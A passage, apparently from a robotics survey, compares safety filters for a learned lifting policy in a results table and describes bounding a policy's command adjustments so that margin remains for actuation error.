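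| Filter | Spilled | Safe but did not lift | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy when needed | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Nearest safe action, smooth $h$ | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead. The smooth filter steered the policy towards a safer grasp, but the robot still stalled in 60% of trials from one of the three starting positions. The smooth filter has no formal guarantee because its model and $h$ are both learned. Neither robot experiment added actuator faults, so these results do not show how much a filter would reduce the success rate with the larger margin that a faulty motor requires.

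Krasowski and colleagues limit the learned policy in advance instead of correcting it during the run. The policy adjusts the commands of a tested controller, and they widen the range of allowed adjustments until the statistical test fails. The widest range that passed must cover both the policy's adjustments and actuation error. If that range allows speed changes of up to 0.002 m/s and the policy uses 0.0015 m/s, only 0.0005 m/s remains for actuation error.
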